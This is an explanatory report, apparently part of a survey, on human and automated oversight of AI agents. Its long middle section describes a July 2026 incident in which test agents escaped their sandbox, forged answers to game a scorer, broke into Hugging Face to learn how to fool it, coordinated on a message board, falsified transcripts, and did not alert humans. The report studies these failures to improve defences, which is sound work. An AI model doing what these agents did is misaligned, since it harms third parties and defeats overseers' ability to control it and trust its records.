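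Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on an app for labelling medical images. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The app mixed in other images with known answers and told people whether they had labelled those correctly. When half of the known images showed cancerous cells, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. Planting known violations among an agent's actions, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, might therefore keep reviewers alert as well as test them.

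Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no helped too. When a fifth of the known images were cancerous, a plain average of nine people's estimates missed far fewer cancerous cells than a majority vote of nine. Correcting the estimates reduced the misses further. The researchers adjusted each person's estimates, averaged nine of them, and adjusted the average with the same formula:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

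Here p is the original estimate, f is the corrected one, and α and β come from the images with known answers. If people tend to underestimate, β will usually be positive. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, an estimate of 35% becomes 59%, which changes the verdict from harmless to cancerous. The majority vote missed 28% of the cancerous cells, while the corrected average missed about 9% and had a false alarm rate of about 3%.

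Serious violations by AI agents are far rarer than one in ten, so reviewers may do worse than these students. This is another reason to run a second automated check on flagged cases. The check raises the share of alerts that are real, so if the same pattern holds, reviewers will be less likely to dismiss a real one.

Reviewers often don't know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained an error that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the error in just 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at four or five out of five.

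A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks that came right after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, and some tasks were much harder than others.

Skill at the work seemed to matter more than experience with agents. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Results improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed. Practice may explain some of that improvement, but feedback takes little effort to give, and reviewers of AI agents rarely learn what they missed unless someone plants errors or rechecks their work.

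### Claude Code and the 97% approval rate

Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Anthropic then made auto mode, the automated check described earlier, the default on most of its individual and team plans.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and five of the requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 995, or 99.5%. A reviewer who approves 97% rejects 30 requests, which could include all five dangerous ones or none. The rate shows that most requests interrupt people unnecessarily, but not how many dangerous ones get through.

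Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. People evidently form a view when they have something substantial to read, though they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous. But an agent may depart from the plan they reviewed. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, yet the office agent turned to the public site only after its plan failed.

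To measure directly how carefully people review permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. In each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's results stayed level.

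Anthropic's totals make it possible to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If either a tester or auto mode could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. On this evidence, a tired or distracted human approver adds almost nothing to a good classifier.

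The experiment probably understates what a careful user can do. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and little of the background knowledge that makes a person's judgement valuable. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. On the less obvious cases described earlier, auto mode missed 17% of Claude's real oversteps and 81% of the forbidden actions in the test of ambiguous permissions. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions.

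Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who choose auto mode may do different work.

Anthropic's advice is fairly cautious. In March it described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and in August it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. There is good evidence that auto mode is safer than approving actions out of habit, but it doesn't show that auto mode is safer than careful review.

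### Green's case against human oversight policies

Many laws rely on people to catch algorithms' mistakes. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made by machines alone, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that none of these approaches offers reliable protection. An agency can avoid a ban on fully automated decisions by having a person sign off on them. Discretion helps only if people use it well. Several studies found that US judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Policies on meaningful oversight usually call for a reviewer who can overrule the algorithm, understands it and doesn't depend on it. But explanations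 can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persists even when people are trained and told to check.

Green also claims that these policies legitimise flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score from a tool called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it can't change a sentence, and if it can, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply.

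Such policies can also shift blame downwards. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives made a serious mistake, but they hadn't chosen to adopt the system.

Green would keep people in charge of government algorithms, but they would use their authority before adoption, when rejecting the whole system is still easy. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would then have to review and approve it.

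This is a good argument against treating a reviewer as proof of safety. A company could misuse the words "a person reviews all alerts" in the same way. The argument applies less well to a user who approves an agent's actions. A user who asked Claude to cancel a job knows which job they meant, while a judge can't know whether a defendant will reoffend, and Green notes that judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one.

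Green also acknowledges some evidence that human reviewers can help. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and people sometimes do better when they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's.

### When human review helps

Later evidence suggests that review can work well when people have something concrete to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that pointed reviewers to evidence in case documents. The cases were debt lawsuits in which the defendant hadn't responded, so the court might rule against them. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over 25% less time on each legal requirement. Errors about the outstanding balance fell by 62%. With a citation, reviewers can check the AI's answer against the original document instead of relying on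 an explanation that may only give them a reason to trust the AI.

People can also make agents more useful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems in which agents did better working with people than alone. These results show that people can supply context and preferences, but not that they would notice a breach.

### Four ways to divide the work

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three roles for people. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision, someone "on the loop" handles exceptions, and someone "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. A company can also have people review a sample of the cases that the monitor didn't flag.

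| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Harmful actions, before they happen | Harm spread over several harmless-looking steps, and danger hidden among routine prompts |
| A person reviews only flags | The monitor's false alarms | Everything the monitor didn't flag |
| A person samples unflagged cases | Common mistakes by the monitor, usually after the fact | Rare violations |
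| A person sets the rules and audits results | Bad rules, and problems that recur across many runs | Single errors, until after the harm |

Approving each action works best when requests are few and important. A manager who gets three requests a week to publish a file outside the company may well read them, but one who gets 200 prompts a day probably won't.

Reviewers who read only what the monitor flags spend much less time, but they depend on its choice of cases. They can also dismiss a real warning, and the earlier calculation of combined layers showed how serious that can be. The history of the Hugging Face breach includes an alert dismissed in June 2026. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the related point that appointing competent reviewers isn't enough, because oversight also depends on which outputs reach them.

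The choice of cases also affects how much people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. A company choosing between two agents should therefore compare how much review each needs as well as how accurate each is.

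Sampling unflagged cases can make up for a weak monitor when errors are common. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When people reviewed only the AI's flags, 17 jurisdictions met their target for reducing errors if the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, and 21 did if it flagged all of them. When people also reviewed unflagged cases, 25 met the target even with the weaker AI. These results depend on assumptions such as reviewers correcting 80% of the real errors they see. Serious violations by AI agents are probably much rarer than payment errors, so sampling would find fewer of them.

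People use their authority best when they set rules and audit results. An auditor can have the faulty shared drive repaired, which someone who only approves actions can't do. But the auditor needs a record of what the agent did, and someone or something else has to stop the first upload to a public site.

For the office agent, it might make sense to have a monitor check every action and ask the manager only when an action would be hard to undo and the instructions don't clearly cover it. A second person would read a sample of the unflagged sessions, with a few planted violations among them. The manager would then see few enough requests to consider each one properly, and the company would find out if the second reviewer had stopped paying attention.

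## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Written rules, automated monitoring and human judgement might each have prevented this. The evidence is unusually good because OpenAI published a long account and let outside investigators read the agents' transcripts.

The ExploitGym test measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so it switched off the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on the isolated environment to contain the agents. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied four private code repositories.

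No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, the agents soon worked out how to forge correct answers. But they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject any answer they hadn't earned, though OpenAI had no such check. Without being told to, they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Expecting their records to be inspected didn't stop the agents from cheating, and it gave them a reason to attack another company.

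### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had signs of trouble more than six weeks before the breach.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Work continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
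| 5 July | A second alert led staff to discover that agents had taken over an internal service | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Evaluations were ready to restart | OpenAI resumed them |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
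| 19 July | A security tool detected suspicious activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved | It told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

The early sightings of a message board were important because the agents later used one to organise the attack. An internal team saw the board in May, and the staff who traced the June alert found it again. Yet by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know in early July that the board existed or what it meant.

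OpenAI doesn't explain the advice of 27 June. One possible reason is that the agents' job was to attack software, so signs of an attack may have looked like the test working as planned. But the staff had also found agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network, which was not part of the test.

Staff responded more thoroughly on 5 July, closing the weakness that the agents had used and reporting it to the software's maker. This did not change the agents' tendency to look for such weaknesses, and by 8 July agents had found another way out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security problem but later concluded that models had caused it by resorting to unacceptable strategies on hard tasks.

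Hugging Face discovered the breach before OpenAI did. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already called in the FBI by the time the two companies spoke, around 20 July. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI, and staff confirmed its connection to the breach only by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. A legal duty to report incidents within a set time of discovery, like California's, could not have sped up OpenAI's discovery, because the deadline is counted from when the company notices the incident.

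### The safeguards that were missing

OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work, and its current system did not cover these evaluations. The alerts staff received came from security and system monitoring, which can detect unusual network activity but not an agent's stated plan.

Those plans were often written in plain words. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". OpenAI also found that the models were very open in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer.

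OpenAI had a good reason to remove some safeguards, since it can't measure a model's full ability if the model refuses dangerous tasks or a filter blocks them. But it could still have run a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, because that doesn't limit what an agent can do.

The agents had written instructions that allowed only one way of solving each task, with a warning that any other would fail. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt, so readers can't tell whether it also required the agents to stay inside the test environment.

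Better instructions might have helped a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and supporting software from its products, and found that the agents' tendency to compromise its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. These experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, so the instructions may explain only part of the reduction. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at this scale, since it would leave about seven of the roughly 700 agents that METR estimates joined the attack. But the agents relied heavily on each other's discoveries, so seven might have achieved very little.

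### Would the monitor have prevented the breach?

The number of agents involved makes it plausible that OpenAI's current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, as the company claims. METR found that 53 agents had posted on the main message board within three hours of its first message, about 50 hours before the breach began. Suppose a poor monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each of these agents. If the chances were independent, it would have missed all 53 with probability:

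0.9⁵³ ≈ 0.4%

The chances wouldn't really be independent, because most of the agents ran on the same model and reasoned in similar ways, so a monitor that missed one might miss many. Still, hundreds of agents discussing a forbidden plan are much easier to catch than one agent that says little, so the claim is better evidence of how visible this incident was than of how good the monitor is.

The test was also run with hindsight. OpenAI improved its later reviews of old transcripts specifically to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, and it doesn't say whether the current monitor benefited from the same work. A company that builds or adjusts a monitor after a breach should expect it to detect that breach. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged every cybersecurity evaluation would have passed this test. A fairer test would use the monitor as it stood in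 early July, or try the current one on a mix of ordinary evaluations and incidents its builders had never seen.

OpenAI's staff received two alerts before the breach. A third, this one quoting the agents, would have been harder to dismiss, but nobody can know how the staff would have responded.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

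Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, others that they had no way to do it. Companies often rely on staff to report a colleague's misconduct, but they could not have relied on these agents to do so.

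Agents also put false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or around 7%. As far as METR could tell, these were all small, obvious experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But METR found the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, so either the monitors read a different log or the two accounts conflict. METR found no agents manipulating their written reasoning to fool the scorer, which suggests that the reasoning was the more trustworthy evidence in this case.

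### The AI analysts' mistakes

The transcripts were too long for three people to read in full. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares their length to about 10,000 novels. At seven hours per novel, one person would need about 35 years of full-time work to read them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI.

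These analysts made ordinary errors. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. METR thinks a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

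More worryingly, the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen access to submit something malicious to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The first analyst didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst then suggested the first might have been too harsh, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board.

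GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that the analysts lied to protect other agents, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed. A simpler explanation is that a model summarising millions of words of reasoning may absorb the assumptions in it. If so, using another company's model might not solve the problem. METR got somewhat better results by changing the analysts' instructions.

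Albergotti concludes that using AI to keep AI in check "came up short". Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". But the investigators could not have done it in the time they had without AI, and the AI analysts did well on at least one task with checkable answers. They traced 93 of 100 messages, which METR had picked at random, to the exact action that produced each one. They were least reliable at judging how bad an action was, so anyone using AI to review incidents should have people read the original record before accepting an innocent explanation.

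### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the dates and agreed the seven questions that METR's investigation would cover. The questions concerned the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the warnings in May, OpenAI's response or the quality of its safeguards. METR also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so its work doesn't confirm the claim that the monitor would have paged staff in time.

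The investigators could not question the research model and had to request data from OpenAI's systems rather than retrieve it themselves, so their findings depended heavily on what they received. They started with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, but later checks suggested that these covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. They did not receive a nearly complete set until the third visit, when they discovered that agents had falsified some entries.

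OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. METR took no payment apart from the computing credits.

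### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning and actions of every model with access to tools, including during training and evaluation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by 18 November, OpenAI said it was monitoring all internal uses involving tools.

OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

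The duty to pause requires staff to stop a run when they are unsure whether an alert is real. In June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they could have continued only by showing that the alert was false, and it was real. But the rule applies only if someone classes the alert as severe. OpenAI is still developing the list of triggers, which will include unauthorised coordination between agents.

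The new deadlines could have prevented agents from reading passwords and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems on 19 July. The security tool raised its alert at 12:03, the agents began reading the secrets at about 14:43, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. The new deadlines would have required staff to pause the runs by about 13:03. To meet that deadline, staff would have had to work out within the hour which runs to stop. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by type, which should make that easier.

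The rule could also wear out the people who apply it. If staff can't rule out one in ten severe alerts, they would pause work about five times a year with one severe alert a week, but about once a day with ten severe alerts a day. At that rate, a team with a deadline would be tempted to declare alerts false too quickly. The automatic shutdown wouldn't prevent this because it triggers only when nobody answers a page.

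OpenAI also plans to specify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Clear authority over restarts might have mattered most on 7 July, when evaluations resumed before the responsible leaders understood how the agents were cooperating. Other changes include separate layers of network restrictions, so that one failure doesn't open a route to the internet, and training that discourages cheating. OpenAI found that it had sometimes unknowingly rewarded earlier versions of this behaviour.

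### What each view can take from the case

The incident supports adding automatic stops, but not relying on software alone to contain agents that are trying to escape. The agents recognised the limits of their task and ignored them, which supports the view that systems must enforce rules. An automatic stop on 27 June would have ended the run whatever the on-call staff thought. But software also enforced the agents' isolation, and they escaped it twice.

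Those who want to keep responsibility with people can reply that the worst mistakes were human decisions. People chose where to run the monitor, let the June run continue and restarted the evaluations in July, which fits Singh's argument that OpenAI was responsible for the conditions behind the breach. But the same facts weaken the case for relying on people to catch such problems, because staff had the authority and two weeks to stop the agents but did not.

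Institutions outside OpenAI acted mostly after the harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Europe's rules may not cover the main model, which OpenAI used only internally. Outside institutions can still hold a company accountable for its mistakes, but none was in a position to stop the agents in this case.

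Hugging Face detected the attack with its own defences, which didn't depend on OpenAI's staff or logs, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. For supporters of layered safeguards, this is the most encouraging part of the incident. The defences may not fully explain why the attack ended, though, because many of the agents had already stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine.

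OpenAI's decision to measure the models' full abilities removed several of its safeguards at once, and the monitor that could have stayed on wasn't running. So the incident is poor evidence about how well a full set of safeguards would have worked. It is also a single case, studied because the safeguards failed. Incidents like this one can show how safeguards fail, but they can't show how often safeguards succeed, because there may be no breach to investigate when one stops an agent at its first attempt.

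## Who checks the monitors?

Developers usually build and run their own monitors, often with their own models, and report on how well those monitors work. OpenAI uses its own models to read the sessions of its internal coding agents, and it decides which alerts are serious and which results to publish. Anthropic uses Claude to search Claude's transcripts. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of its own models.

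A developer has good reasons to do this work itself, since it holds the logs and knows the systems. But it also benefits from favorable results, and even an honest developer can overlook a gap. For example, Anthropic's first search for cases in which Claude had reached the internet left out a set of transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company noticed the omission while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Preparing complete evidence for an outside reviewer can therefore reveal gaps before the reviewer has read any of it.

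### What an outsider would need to verify

An outsider needs a precise claim to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could verify or disprove. An auditor could check the claim "Our monitor reads every session in which a model can run code, within 30 minutes", but "Our monitoring is robust" is too vague to audit.

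An outsider can check coverage fairly easily by starting from the billing system's list of computing jobs rather than the monitor's own log, which lists only the sessions it read. A random sample of those jobs would reveal common gaps but could miss rare ones. Gaps also tend to be concentrated in one kind of work, so the outsider should sample each kind of use separately, including training, evaluations and contractors' work. OpenAI's monitor, for example, covered almost all internal coding sessions but not the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach.

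Detection is harder to check. Planted violations help, but an outsider can also search the real records independently and compare the results with the monitor's. Suppose the monitor found 40 violations, the outsider found 30, and 20 of these were the same. If the two searches are independent, the estimated total is:

(40 × 30) / 20 = 60

The monitor caught 20 of the 30 violations the outsider found, so it probably caught about two-thirds of all violations. Together the two searches found 50, which suggests that both missed about ten more. But if both searches use similar models, they will tend to find the same easy cases, and this method will overestimate the share of violations the monitor catches.

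These checks work only if the records are accurate and complete. In an October 2026 piece listed in its *Updates*, METR argues that AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as other security-critical systems. Agents had falsified some of the transcripts from the July incident.

A record can also be accurate but leave out what an investigator needs. Suppose the office agent gets a new label each morning. If it reads the customer database on Monday and uploads a file on Tuesday, the log appears to show two unrelated agents, so neither the investigator nor a rule that depends on the agent's path can connect the two steps. If the log records the upload as "approved" without naming who approved it, the company can't tell whether a manager agreed or another agent did. A useful record needs an identifier that stays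 with the agent, including when it hands work to another agent, and the name of the person behind each approval.

Finally, an outsider needs to know how people respond to alerts, because alerts did not prevent the July breach. A sample of past alerts that lists the time of each, the decision made and who made it would show how often staff act. Comparing that sample with the company's public statements would show how much the company discloses.

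### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic concluded in its risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment here means that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. METR staff reviewed that part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with the conclusion as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

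That reason will weaken as models improve. Anthropic's argument combines several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from some kinds of misalignment. If a later model can do much more without anyone noticing, the company will have to rely more on the safeguards, which METR found less convincing.

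The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed with its conclusion but weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. This is a serious criticism, because the methods might have produced the same reassuring result if the risk had been higher.

METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company had left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. This is a good argument for giving outsiders access to unpublished evidence, though the public still can't read the examples and has to rely on METR's judgement of them.

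Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they assessed the company's account of its monitors but did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

METR has also helped test both companies' monitoring directly. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system, in work published in March 2026. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee then spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's, in work published in October. Both tests found new weaknesses. It is worrying that one or two people could find them in three weeks, but deliberate attacks don't measure how often an ordinary agent would find the same gaps. A company would need these attacks to find weak points,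 and would need to compare independent searches to estimate its miss rate.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have traditionally tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also doesn't show whether monitors cover every use or how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo therefore wants "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with the same access as its employees.

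Testing just before release can also leave too little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

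In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team has, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

But the public may not see the evidence that evaluators see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know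 roughly how much is missing. But they can't judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly, and METR thought that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

A report on a monitor would raise the same difficulty, perhaps more sharply. A detailed account of what the monitor misses would help outsiders judge it but also help people evade it. Publishing miss rates while keeping individual weaknesses private might be a reasonable compromise.

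### Apollo's pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods used to align and control them or their successors.

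Apollo will test four claims. It had argued in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) that a developer must be able to make all of them confidently to continue safely. Each is specific enough that evidence could count against it:

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | A training task that rewarded a model for getting around a control |
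| Strong tests do not lead models to attempt subversion | A test in which a model attempts it |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | An attempt in the company's records |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | An attempt whose reasoning reveals nothing suspicious |

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection. If monitors can't recognise subversion, a year of records without any known attempt is weak evidence that none took place. The claim about detection is also the hardest to establish, because the evaluators could look for undetectable reasoning and find none even if it exists. As models reason more without writing anything down, success in older tests will be weaker evidence that monitors can detect subversion.

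Under the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If the logs show the outage, Apollo can report it, subject to redaction. If the logs are missing and OpenAI won't confirm the outage, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined to confirm it and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours,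 but it is least useful when records are poor, which is when staff are most likely to know something the records don't show.

### Access at OpenAI for METR and Transluce

OpenAI plans a review by METR that comes closer to testing the monitors. According to Mowshowitz, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. It will have access to saved versions of the model and to the training, evaluation and monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within those limits. Comparing METR's findings with the monitoring records should help estimate what the monitor missed.

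OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another assessment of its monitors, linked to a proposal METR published in October. It could show whether OpenAI has fixed the weaknesses found in the first one without creating others.

Transluce has the narrower task of examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture problems such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of a six-week pilot from early December. Transluce's staff can read models' raw reasoning, including that of at least one model OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

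Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. This restriction seems especially important after July 2026, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, but it couldn't tell the public.

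Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which avoids one conflict of interest, but OpenAI covers computing costs and approves the staff who take part. Access can also influence an evaluator, as METR acknowledged after the July investigation.

Many researchers think the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

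OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Although a first pilot needn't cover everything, staff messages would be particularly useful for checking how people respond to alerts, because an official log might show that a run continued but omit the discussion that led to the decision.

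### Three dismissals at OpenAI

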